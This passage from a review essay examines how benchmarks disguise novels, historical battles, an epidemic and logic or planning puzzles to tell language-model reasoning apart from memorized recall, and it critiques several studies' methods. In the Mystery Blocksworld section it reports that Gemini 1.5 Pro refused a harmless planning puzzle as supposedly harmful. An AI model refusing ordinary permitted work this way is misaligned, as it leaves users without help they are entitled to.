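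Jiang and Ferraro also told the models to reason from relationships, events and traits instead of recalling who said what. In their table, which covers six tests and three models, this instruction lowered 15 of the 18 scores after renaming, left one unchanged and raised two. They nevertheless write that it partly restored performance.

### Detective stories and long novels

Detective stories should suit this kind of test well, since the author is meant to put the clues in the text. Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini out-of-copyright mysteries, many by Conan Doyle, and asked who the culprit was. Each story came in five versions: one with the original names, one with all the characters' names swapped, and three with names from Harry Potter, Hollywood or Bollywood. The models did best with the original names. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored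 84% and that its score fell by only about 1–3% when the names changed.

Gupta writes in the abstract that widely recognized names did the most harm, but reports in the results section that scores were higher with the famous names than with the swapped ones. Gupta suggests that the models benefited from familiar names. Another explanation is possible if "swapped" means that the characters in a story exchanged names. The remembered culprit's name would then belong to an innocent character, and a model that answered from memory would be wrong. A version with Harry Potter names doesn't have this problem, because the remembered name no longer appears in the story.

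The small effect of new names doesn't show that the models solved the mysteries. Gupta doesn't mention removing the endings, and a model that reads the final chapter can simply report whom the detective accuses. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) makes the related criticism that the models only had to name the culprit, not pick out the clues, so nobody can tell what evidence they used.

Tests of long-text reading have also replaced names as a precaution against recall. *∞Bench* (InfiniteBench, 2024) replaced the names of main characters and other prominent entities in whole novels to make "fake novels". *XL²Bench* (2024) replaced names, places and times, and translated novels between English and Chinese. Translation probably adds little protection, since GPT-4o often recognized translated books in tests by Srivastava and colleagues.

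The renamed novels from InfiniteBench are still in use. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) tests models on 229 multiple-choice questions about 58 of them, with inputs of up to 746,000 tokens. A model that reads that much of a famous novel has many chances to recognize the plot. The renamed versions also date from 2024, so newer models may have trained on them. To tell whether the renaming worked, an evaluator needs scores on both the renamed and original versions.

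### Newer models

*STAGE* made that comparison with four newer models, which answered 5,010 questions about the screenplays using passages retrieved by a search system. With new names, GPT-5.5 fell from 62.5% to 61.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.6% to 60.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B each gained 0.6 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. When the models saw only the questions, their scores dropped by more than 40 points, so they were getting most of their answers from the passages when they had them.

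The question-only scores also help show whether the models relied on memory. These scores were between 11.2% and 19.8% with the original names. All four fell with the new names, by 1.4 to 3.1 points, but none of these falls was significant either. So explicit names gave the models little help even when they had only the question. The models may still have recognized some films from the events in the questions, or from leftover names such as Weston.

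One part of the test did show a possible sign of recall. The models played a character at a fixed point in the story and had to avoid using anything the character didn't yet know. All four did better at this with new names, by 0.01 to 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Perhaps the original names led them to draw on later events. But the differences are tiny, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance findings.

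Scores fell further in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, where four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average across two sets of new names. A model that the researchers had trained for the task kept its score under both sets, so the new names probably didn't make many of the questions unanswerable. The other models may have lost points because they had been remembering the scenes, or just because they handled the new names less well.

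*MemoReason* (2026) tried to separate the effect of names from that of other details, using factual documents instead of fiction. On questions whose answers stayed the same, changing only the names lowered the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 58.25% to 54.47%, while changing the numbers and dates made almost no difference. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B showed the reverse pattern, scoring 84.77% with new names and 82.05% with new numbers and dates. Changing both at once would hide this difference between the models. An evaluator could also test whether new names are a problem in themselves by renaming the characters in an unpublished story, since memory of the story couldn't explain a lower score there.

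## Disguising historical battles and other past events

Battles need a more thorough disguise than novels. A model mostly recalls the course of events at Waterloo, which stays the same when Napoleon and Wellington are renamed. The date, places, regiments and weapons can each identify the battle too. An evaluator has to replace all of these with general descriptions but keep the force ratios, terrain and objectives, because they determine the outcome.

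### Which history tests need a disguise

Some history tests measure knowledge, and disguising the history would ruin them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists 36,577 multiple-choice questions, each about a named polity (a state or other political community) in a given period. The model has to say whether some characteristic was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. Removing the polity's name would make the question unanswerable, because the task is to recall a fact about that polity. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, got about 53% right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

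Disguising a historical event is useful when a test is meant to show that a model can reason from a described situation to a decision or an outcome. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five tests of models' historical abilities and found that performance collapsed with the move from contaminated to decontaminated material, from Western to global history, and from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognizing patterns but cannot yet reason historically.

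Only the first of those drops bears directly on recall. A model that does worse on the history of less documented regions may know less about them, which isn't evidence of how well it reasons. Open-ended questions are harder for people too, since there are no options to choose from. Comparing results across different benchmarks also changes the questions and the grading along with the factor being studied. Hutchinson submitted the paper in November 2025, so the conclusion can't cover models released since then.

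### Turning a battle into an anonymous scenario

Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, describe this kind of disguise in detail. Their test, CMDEF, has ten scenarios adapted from free wargame scenarios on the website of GHQ, which makes miniature military models. The worked example is "Black Monday", 13 September 1943, when German forces counterattacked the Allied troops who had landed at Salerno in southern Italy a few days earlier. The Allies held on. These are some of the changes:

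| Original | Disguised version |
|---|---|
| "Black Monday" | "Operation Granite Passage" |
| Americans | Side A (Defenders) |
| Germans | Side B (Attackers) |
| M4 Sherman | Medium Tank |
| PzIVf2 (a German tank) | Medium Tank |
| Jeep | Light Vehicle |
| 158th Field Artillery Battalion | Artillery Battalion |
| PanzerGrenadier Regiment | Infantry with transport |
| 13 September 1943; Salerno, Italy | removed |
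| Clark, Montgomery, von Vietinghoff | removed |

Doumanas and colleagues kept the ratio of forces, terrain such as the river and its ford, and the conditions for victory. They then described each side under the same seven headings, including its forces, weaknesses, strategy and objectives, so that the layout would not reveal anything either.

Describing equipment generically can change the problem. If the Sherman and the German tank both become a "Medium Tank", any difference between their guns disappears unless the scenario's equipment ratings preserve it. But giving the exact gun caliber and armor thickness would identify the tank, and therefore the war. An evaluator can't avoid this trade-off entirely. The best safeguard is probably to show an expert the original and disguised versions and ask whether any lost detail could have changed the answer.

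It is also unclear how much of the wargame Doumanas and colleagues kept. They write in one passage that they kept the 15-turn structure and the reinforcements that arrive on turn 7, but in another that they removed turn structures and reinforcement cycles. A model that reads about turns can recognize the scenario as a game, and might reason about how game designers balance the two sides.

Whole countries are even harder to disguise. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to play the countries in simulations of the two world wars and China's Warring States period. Each country has a profile covering its leadership, military capability, resources, historical background, key policies and public morale. In the First World War simulation, one country is a constitutional monarchy with pragmatic, stoic leaders, and another is an autocratic empire bent on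 military expansion. Anyone who has read about 1914 could identify Britain and Germany from these descriptions, even without their names. But removing the descriptions would also remove most of the reasons a country might have for going to war.

Hua and colleagues checked their simulations' accuracy against documented history, which rewards a model for remembering who allied with whom. Running the simulation with and without real names could show how much memory contributes, but only if both runs used the same instructions and the countries were scored at the same point. If only the named run included an instruction to reproduce history, a higher score could come from that instruction. Training a model further on a false history wouldn't show how much memory contributes, because the model could learn the false version and still keep the true one.

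### What the CMDEF scores measure

Doumanas and colleagues gave their scenarios to three models from early 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and DeepSeek R1. Six military officers answered the same prompts: two newly graduated second lieutenants, two captains with about 15 years of service and two colonels with more than 32. The prompts covered, in order, an assessment of both sides, opening moves, a staff debate, an unexpected setback and an explanation of the result.

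Graders compared each answer with a list of facts about the battle. A fact counted only if the answer stated it explicitly. If an answer states $TP$ of the facts, leaves out $FN$ of them and makes $FP$ claims that contradict the evidence, then

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is precision. $R$ is usually called recall, though here it has nothing to do with memory. On Salerno, o3 stated 26 of the 30 facts and made 3 false claims, so its precision was 0.897, its $R$ was 0.867 and its F1 was 0.881. Its F1 was slightly higher than any officer's.

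Averaged over the ten scenarios, the order was different. The best officer, a captain, scored 0.893, and the other officers scored between 0.847 and 0.882. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.874, o3 0.865 and DeepSeek R1 0.806. Doumanas and colleagues read this as evidence that the best models are close to expert level and got there by reasoning, since the disguise had ruled out recall.

The scores can't support the second half of that claim, because nobody ran the scenarios with the real names, and a score on the disguised test alone fits several explanations. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 0.95 on the named versions, the disguise would have removed some useful knowledge. If it had scored the same 0.874, then either it hadn't been using memory of the battles or the disguise had failed to block it.

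An answer can get a high F1 without much reasoning. Some of the facts concern terrain, weather and resource limits, which the scenario also describes, so an answer can earn credit for them by repeating its input. Turning points and later consequences are the facts that matter for reasoning, and scoring them separately would be much more informative.

Doumanas and colleagues praise Claude for tracing the effects of the failed German counterattack "across the Italian theater", but the disguised scenario mentions neither Germans nor Italy. Most likely the researchers changed "Side B" back to the real names when they wrote up the result. If the words were Claude's, it had recognized the setting. The researchers have posted the models' full answers, so anyone can check.

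All nine participants also picked the right winner in all ten scenarios. Somebody tossing a coin would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts, so the participants weren't guessing. But a question that everyone answers correctly can't distinguish good reasoning from poor reasoning, or either from memory. Perhaps the scenario descriptions made the stronger side obvious. The officers might also have recognized some of the battles. They probably study Salerno more than most people do, but Doumanas and colleagues don't report checking for recognition.

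The scoring also has smaller problems. Each model answered every scenario five times in separate sessions, but the paper uses only the fifth answer. The researchers say in one place that they chose it because it had the most complete and coherent reasoning, and in another that they had fixed the choice before running anything. Only the first procedure would inflate the models' scores. Averaging all five answers would have avoided this problem and made better use of the data. The paper also gives the number of facts as 300 in most places but 315 in the table on how well the graders agreed.

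### Could any model have named these battles?

Doumanas and colleagues asked the three models whether each of the ten scenarios resembled a historical battle. No model named the right source for any of them. This is the main evidence that the disguise worked, and the researchers took it as confirmation that the models' answers did not come from memory.

Judging by their titles and dates, though, some of these battles never took place. "The North German Plain" pits NATO against the Warsaw Pact in 1977. In "Saving Marshal Tito", Soviet forces advance on a city in 1969 against local militias and NATO-backed paratroopers. NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought a war, and the Soviet Union did not invade Tito's Yugoslavia. "Black, White and Red", an armored assault on Balkan cities in 1982, looks invented too, since the region was not at war that year. The battles come from a wargaming site, and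 wargamers like hypothetical conflicts. No model can name the historical source of a battle that has none, so its failure to name one doesn't show whether the disguise works.

The invented battles also undermine the perfect record in predicting winners. Doumanas and colleagues write that they compared predictions with the actual historical results, but an invented battle has no such result, so its "correct" winner must have come from the wargame material or from whoever adapted it. Matching that winner may mean only that the participants and the designer interpreted the same force ratios the same way.

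Salerno is a fairer test because the battle was real and is well documented, but the check still has a weakness. The researchers deliberately chose a misleading title, "Operation Granite Passage", to suggest a river crossing and remind models of other battles. A model that names the wrong river crossing may have been misled by the title. The false clue makes the disguise look more effective than it would with a neutral label such as "Scenario 1", and it could also distort the model's analysis of the battle.

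The wrong answer for Salerno was also close, since the model compared the scenario to major river crossings of the right war, the Second World War. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' statement that the models placed the battles in entirely different eras and regions. Knowing the war helps considerably, because a model may then remember that the Allied beachheads at Anzio and in Normandy survived German counterattacks, and conclude that this one will too. It would get the winner right partly from memory, without recognizing Salerno.

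A better check would give credit for identifying the right period, war or region as well as the exact battle. It would also compare the results with those for the named version. "Throw at Stonne", a fight in France in 1940, is much less famous than Waterloo. If a model knows nothing about Stonne even when given the name, its failure to recognize the disguised version doesn't show that the disguise works.

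### Discarding the scenarios that models remember

An evaluator can also start with many scenarios, test the models' memory of each and throw out the ones they know. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *WARBENCH*, a test of 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. They replaced country names with labels such as "Nation A", places with geographic descriptions, people with their roles, and weapons with general categories.

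When a war was too large for one scenario, they picked a single engagement within it. For the Chinese Civil War, they used the Handan campaign of 1945. They wanted to test specific decisions rather than the management of a whole war, but the choice probably also helps the disguise, since most models will have been trained on far more text about the outcome of the war than about Handan.

To look for signs of memory, the researchers then gave the models the beginning of a scenario and checked whether the continuation closely matched the standard historical records. For open models, they also used Shi and colleagues' membership inference method. They discarded any scenario that prompted explicit historical recall or failed the detection threshold.

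This is stricter than asking a model once to name the battle, but both tests mainly detect remembered wording. If Li and colleagues ran the probability test on the finished text, a scenario about "Nation A" could pass simply because it was written after the model was trained, even if the model could recall the war well. The continuation test would also miss recall when a model gave the right events in different words. Closed models had only the continuation test, since the probability test needs token probabilities.

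Li and colleagues also used a language model, DeepSeek R1, to check facts and resolve conflicts between sources when writing the scenarios, and human experts reviewed the results. If DeepSeek R1 resolved a conflict by recalling its training data, the scenario would contain the version of events that models tend to recall. The reviewers may have caught such cases, but a recalled detail would be hard to spot if it agreed with one of the sources.

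Knowing the outcome of a battle helps a model less in WARBENCH than in a test that asks who won. Li and colleagues score the quality of a recommended decision and whether it complies with the laws of war, and the historical commander may have done badly on both. Recall could still help, because the legal dilemmas come from precedents in the International Committee of the Red Cross's case database, and a model that recognizes a case could remember how lawyers judged it. To screen for this, an evaluator would have to ask the model about the legal dispute as well as the battle.

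Discarding remembered scenarios also changes the test, because those that remain tend to be obscure conflicts or well-known ones that were disguised unusually well. They give a fairer measure of reasoning about unfamiliar situations, but they can't show how much a model relies on memory in famous ones. To measure that, evaluators should keep the rejected scenarios and report scores on them separately. They also have to repeat the screening for each new model, since it may recognize scenarios that earlier models did not.

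### Recognizing history in fantasy and science fiction

Some models can recognize an event even when every person, place and object has changed. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten fantasy or science fiction retellings of each of 27 historical events. The stories never named the event or the people and places involved.

In one of them, the planet Xylos runs on a form of energy called chronitons. A sudden failure in the energy network sends citizens rushing to the Data Banks to withdraw what they have stored, and the banks collapse one after another. The planet's leader makes things worse by raising barriers that cut off trade with other star systems. A scholar argues for putting energy directly into the system, and a new leader starts huge public projects and stops tying the chroniton's value to a distant star. On a neighboring moon, the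 crisis brings an aggressive strongman to power.

The disguised account describes the Great Depression, with bank runs, tariffs, Keynes, the New Deal, the end of the gold standard and the rise of Hitler. Its surface details are entirely new, but the sequence of causes and effects makes the event recognizable, and a disguise for a reasoning test has to preserve that sequence.

Ahuja and colleagues gave the stories to models with three different instructions. One asked a "historian" to determine whether the author was alluding to a historical event. The others asked a literary critic or an ordinary reader for an in-depth analysis and didn't mention history. The models identified the correct event this often:

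| Model | Historian | Critic | Ordinary reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 61.5% | 44.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.2% | 44.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.0% | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63.0% | 11.1% | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.9% | 8.1% | 9.3% |

These rates would probably be lower for a careful disguise. The researchers told the writing model to include hidden clues to the event, and they acknowledge that the stories are not subtle. Transparent stories suited them because they wanted to find out what affects a model's interpretation. An evaluator disguising a battle would remove such clues.

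The differences between models are still useful, because every model read the same stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the stories, recognized fewer than half of them, while GPT-5 missed only 7%. So it isn't enough to check a disguise with a weak model, or with the model that wrote it. All the models in the table date from 2025, and later models may recognize stories that these missed.

The instructions also made a large difference. GPT-5 mini found the event in 63.0% of the stories when asked to look for one, but in only 5.2% when asked for an ordinary reader's analysis. An evaluator who searches a model's test answers for the name of a battle could therefore miss many cases where the model could recognize it. When the model didn't mention the event, it may not have made the connection, or it may have made it and written about something else. Ahuja and colleagues didn't ask the models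 to predict how the stories continued, so their results don't show whether recognizing an event would have changed a prediction.

Small details left in a disguised text also help a model identify the real event. Adding an author's name that fitted the event's culture, such as an Indian name for an event in India, raised GPT-5's identification rate as an ordinary reader from 44.8% to 57.4%. The name gives no information about the plot, but it narrows the search to one part of the world. A surname or river name left in a disguised battle could do the same.

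### Comparing hidden and disclosed versions

An evaluator who can't make a past event unrecognizable can still measure how much the event's identity affects the model's answers by giving the model the same task with more or less of that identity hidden. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for the COVID-19 epidemic in France.

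Mao and colleagues used language models to predict how much people would reduce their contacts during an epidemic. They gave the model a real person's diary of contacts from before the epidemic, along with the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and it predicted which of those contacts would still take place. In one example, a 45-year-old had met eight people on an ordinary day, including two at work, two at home and one on public transport. The researchers combined thousands of these predictions into weekly estimates and fed them into a model of how the disease spreads.

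The obvious danger is that a language model remembers what happened in France in 2020. In their main experiments, the researchers therefore left out the calendar dates and called the disease only a "febrile respiratory infectious disease". They then tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with two other versions of the prompt:

| Version | Disease | Country | Date | State of the epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
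| Deeper masking | unnamed | hidden | hidden | general descriptions |
| Standard masking | unnamed | France | hidden | exact numbers |
| Full disclosure | COVID-19 | France | given | exact numbers |

For the week of 2 November 2020, for instance, the fully disclosed prompt gave 4,794 new deaths, up from 3,154 the week before. The deeply masked prompt described deaths as very high for the size of the population and rising steeply. Mao and colleagues had fixed the cutoffs for such descriptions in advance, so they couldn't adjust them to get a convenient result. The diaries, the restrictions, the decision and the scoring stayed the same across the prompts.

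Deeper masking and full disclosure barely changed the estimates. Over 68 weeks, the average number of contacts differed from the standard version by 6.3% with deeper masking and 7.0% with full disclosure, counting differences in either direction. These differences mostly cancelled out, so the overall average was 2.2% lower with deeper masking and 2.1% higher with full disclosure.

Mao and colleagues also compared four-week forecasts of hospital admissions, using a score that penalizes forecasts for missing the true figure and for being too vague, so lower is better. The score was 1,380 with deeper masking, 1,298 with standard masking and 1,241 with full disclosure. The forecasts improved only slightly as more of the epidemic's identity was revealed. For comparison, forecasts based on people's recorded movements scored 2,443.

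Going from standard masking to full disclosure is the cleaner comparison of the two because it adds only the event's identity. It improved the score by about 4%. Deeper masking removes exact numbers as well as the country's name, and those numbers would help even a forecaster who had never heard of COVID-19. Some or all of the 6% loss under deeper masking could therefore come from missing information. An evaluator could separate the effect of the name from that of the numbers by removing only the name in one test and only the numbers in another.

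This is a much better design than CMDEF's, but the small differences have two possible explanations. GPT-4o mini may have made little use of its memory of the epidemic, or it may have recognized COVID-19 in all three versions, so that disclosing the name added no information. The second explanation is quite plausible. Even the most heavily masked prompt describes lockdowns, curfews, closed workplaces, and a rule against leaving home except for essential trips, exercise and groceries, in an epidemic that has brought 33 weeks of restrictions. Most people who lived through 2020 would recognize COVID-19 from that description. Mao and colleagues don't report asking the model to identify the epidemic, though this would have been easy. They do acknowledge that their comparison can't rule out an influence from training data, and that the method has yet to be shown to work on a new epidemic.

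Some of the forecasts could provide a sharper test of recall. The model had to assume that current restrictions would continue, so it had no warning of France's second lockdown, which began at the end of October 2020. With standard masking, the forecasts starting in the weeks of 12 and 26 October overestimated people's contacts by 51% and 38%, relative to the model's own later estimates with the actual restrictions. A model that had learned about the lockdown in training could have done better once it was given the date. If full disclosure sharply reduced the errors in those two forecasts and left the other errors unchanged, that would be hard to explain without recall. An average over all 13 starting weeks could easily hide the effect.

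## Rewording or re-encoding a puzzle without changing its logic

A logic puzzle is easier to disguise than a novel or a battle because only the relations between its parts matter. A novel's plot is still recognizable after the names are changed, and a disguised battle has to keep the same course of events. In a logic puzzle, an evaluator can swap people and objects for others of the same kind, replace whole categories (jobs instead of nationalities), use invented words, or change the spelling. These changes preserve the answer as long as the relations stay the same.

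### One puzzle in three vocabularies

Suppose a Dane, a Greek and a Pole live in a row of houses numbered from left to right, and their pets are a cat, a dog and a zebra. The table gives three clues in their original version, then in two rewritten versions. In the second version, a baker, a nurse and a pilot sit in a row and play the flute, the harp and the drum. In the third, a velk, a dorb and a sarn stand in a row and have a nuft, a plib and a gosk.

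| | Original | New objects | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue 1 | The Dane is in house 1. | The baker is in seat 1. | The velk is in place 1. |
| Clue 2 | The dog is immediately to the right of the Dane. | The harp is immediately to the right of the baker. | The plib is immediately to the right of the velk. |
| Clue 3 | The Greek has the zebra. | The nurse has the drum. | The dorb has the gosk. |
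| Question | Who has the cat? | Who has the flute? | Who has the nuft? |

Clue 1 puts the Dane in house 1, so clue 2 puts the dog in house 2. The Greek and the zebra share a house, which can't be the Dane's or the dog's, so it is house 3. That leaves house 1 for the cat, with the Dane. The same steps put the baker in seat 1, the harp in seat 2, and the nurse and the drum in seat 3, so the baker has the flute. They also put the velk in place 1, the plib in place 2, and the dorb and the gosk in place 3, so the velk has the nuft.

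Small mistakes in rewording can change a puzzle's logic. If "dog" and "zebra" become invented words such as "plib" and "gosk", readers have to be told that the two belong to the same category, because they can no longer infer it. Omitting the word "immediately" would also allow the dog to be in house 3 and the Greek and the zebra in house 2, so the puzzle would have two valid grids.

### Disguised zebra puzzles

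Einstein's puzzle and the zebra puzzle are famous grid puzzles, each with five houses and five categories, and their solutions are widely available online. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, wrote 19 variants of each. One variant only made the wording uniform, so that "The Brit lives in a Red house" became "The british is the person who likes red". Three kept the categories but changed every item, such as yellow to azure. The other 15 replaced between one and five whole categories, such as drinks with hobbies.

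The study tested nine models on the puzzles: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, and six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. A model's score was the share of the 25 cells it filled in correctly, and random placement would average 0.20. The two GPT models were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle but fell almost to chance when every item or every category was new. DeepSeek R1 did well with up to two new categories and worse with more. Scores on the zebra puzzle were lower overall, and once more than two categories had changed, only R1 did significantly better than chance.

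Beyer and Reed also asked some of the models for the position of one item at a time. Across the 25 items in Einstein's puzzle, GPT-4o averaged 92% on the original, 85% with the uniform wording, 24% with new items and 36% with five new categories. The new wording therefore lowered accuracy only slightly while the familiar items were there. R1's mistakes suggest recall even more strongly, because it filled in the unchanged rows of a partly disguised puzzle perfectly but made errors in the changed ones.

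Beyer and Reed then generated 4,250 new grid puzzles. On those with five categories of five items, Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.34 and Qwen 2.5-72B scored 0.20. The open models tested on both sets scored about the same on the disguised classics as on new puzzles of that size, as we would expect if the disguise had removed the benefit of having seen the originals. Beyer and Reed didn't test the GPT models or R1 on the new puzzles, so this comparison is missing for the models whose scores had the most room to fall.

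The uniform wording leaves unclear whether houses must be adjacent, a flaw that the comparison doesn't address. "Lives next to" became "is on the left or right of", and the zebra puzzle's "immediately to the right" lost its "immediately". The printed prompt doesn't explain what was meant. Even the original Einstein puzzle has the green house only "on the left of" the white one. If that can mean anywhere to the left, at least one grid with the green house first and the white house last satisfies all 15 clues but matches only 11 of the 25 cells in the published solution.

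A model has to interpret a word like "left" when it works from a disguised version of a puzzle, but not if it remembers the published solution. Beyer and Reed noticed that the GPT models often read such clues too loosely, and counted this as an error. Some of the drop in performance on disguised puzzles may therefore come from unclear clues.

### Language puzzles in a new spelling

Replacing the nouns doesn't work for puzzles about real languages, because solvers have to analyse the words themselves. In the UK Linguistics Olympiad, school students get words or sentences from an unfamiliar language with translations, work out the grammar, and translate something new. A model that already knows the language can translate without working out the grammar from the examples. To prevent this, *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) respelled the foreign words in 82 of these problems.

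One way to re-encode a language puzzle is to replace its letters consistently throughout, treating combinations such as "sh" as single units. The replacements can't be random, because grammar often depends on sound. The Turkish suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. A respelling can swap one of these pairs of vowels for another, but it must keep each pair together. For example, *evsiz* ("homeless") could become *ovsuz*, which still follows the pattern. If *e* became *o* but *i* became *ü*, the result would be *ovsüz*, and the link between the two vowels would be much harder to see.

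Khouja and colleagues wrote separate respelling rules for each problem. They kept loanwords that solvers might need, such as *bòkòsè* ("box") in Taa, and the names of people, gods and sacred places. They replaced the language's name with "Language X" and made up to six respelled versions of each problem. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved the problems.

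The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems. GPT-5 scored highest on the respelled ones, with 0.48, compared with 0.44 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, a model from early 2025. GPT-5 scored 0.81 on the easiest respelled problems but no more than about 0.31 on the hardest, so the difficulty of the puzzles partly explains its low average.

To see how much models could do without reasoning, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems. GPT-4o still got 8% right in the original spelling but only 2% after respelling. It correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, for instance, without the examples it was supposed to learn from.

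The models may also have seen the olympiad problems themselves, since past papers are online. Khouja and colleagues therefore tested four models on five problems from 2025 that were not yet online. With respelling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 0.25 to 0.15, GPT-4o's from 0.16 to 0.09, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.25 to 0.20 and o3-mini's from 0.10 to 0.08. Five problems are very few, but these drops can't come from remembering published answers, so knowing the language is enough to create a gap.

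Respelling also lowered scores more in well-documented languages. Scores fell by 0.59 on a Japanese problem, 0.59 on a Finnish one and 0.57 on an Italian one. Khouja and colleagues used the number of speakers as a proxy for how much text a model has learned from, and found significantly larger falls for languages with more speakers at the two hardest levels. The proxy is crude because Finnish has only about five million speakers but is widely used online.

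### Mystery Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a standard planning puzzle in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. The hand can hold one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top. Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but replaces the words. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and "block A is on block B" becomes "block A craves block B".

For years, language models failed almost completely when a puzzle was changed this way. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model on the plain version, solved 62.6% of them, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the mystery version. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to try, on the grounds that answering would be harmful.

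OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the mystery ones. The published replacement words might have been in its training data, so Valmeekam and colleagues also tried random strings, and the model solved 37.3%. They changed the prompt format at the same time, so the further drop is hard to interpret. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar gap in Logistics, a puzzle about deliveries, where o1-preview fell from 94% to 52%.

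The choice of replacement words greatly affected accuracy. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, on 300 four-block puzzles. The model solved 96% in plain words and 35% in the standard mystery words. Across 15 sets of replacement words, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new words made sense together, such as "plant" and "harvest" or terms from a court case, and better when they were unrelated.

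The action words' wrong meanings seem to interfere with solving the puzzle, which is different from losing access to a remembered solution. When Kharlapenko and colleagues took the model's internal representations of these words from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in new ones, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. The model had evidently spent part of its effort learning what the words stood for.

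Given a Blocksworld puzzle reworded with random strings, QwQ-32B unexpectedly recognized it and translated the strings back, using about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Random strings can hide a puzzle less well than misleading words.

The newest results come from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, whose latest version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning puzzles, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and then replaced every name with a random string. The table shows how many tasks each model solved:

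| Model | All 360 tasks, plain | All 360 tasks, random strings | 45 Blocksworld tasks, plain | 45 Blocksworld tasks, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 5.7% of its solved tasks, against 25.9% for GPT-5 and 40.8% for DeepSeek R1. It solved 231, nearly as many as the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning conventional planning program that isn't affected by names. But Gemini 3.1 Pro needed much more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit. On Blocksworld alone, Gemini 3 Pro did better with random strings, though each model had only one attempt per task, so differences of a few tasks could be chance.

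Recognizing the puzzles doesn't explain the model's success. In its written reasoning, it consistently identified four of the eight puzzles, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. It lost seven of 104 tasks in the recognized puzzles and seven of 141 in the others. Since the tasks were new, recognition could only have helped it recall a method, such as putting every block on the table before building the new stacks.

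### Are strange words just harder to read?

A tokenizer usually keeps a common word whole but splits an unfamiliar string into several pieces. Those pieces may be hard to work with even for a model that has no memory of the original puzzle. If so, part of the drop in performance in these experiments comes from the unfamiliar text rather than from lost recall.

Unfamiliar tokens can't fully explain the difficulty, because "attack" and "craves" are ordinary words, as are most of the replacements in the zebra puzzles. But the new vocabulary can cause difficulty in other ways. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the key for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into plain Blocksworld, and it scored 10%. If its only problem had been failing to recognize the puzzle, its score should have returned to about 35%.

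Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced increasing shares of the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 67.5% with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. It never refused, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions that broke the rules. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole fall to the loss of meaningful words, which goes too far because meaningless names can also be harder to tokenize and copy, and the scoring rejected any action whose name wasn't in the new vocabulary.

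Khouja and colleagues tested the tokenizer explanation directly with Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model from 2024. They put dashes between the letters of the foreign words, or made the tokenizer treat each letter separately, so that original and respelled words were cut up in the same way:

| Spelling | Normal tokens | Dashes | Single letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
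| Respelled | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

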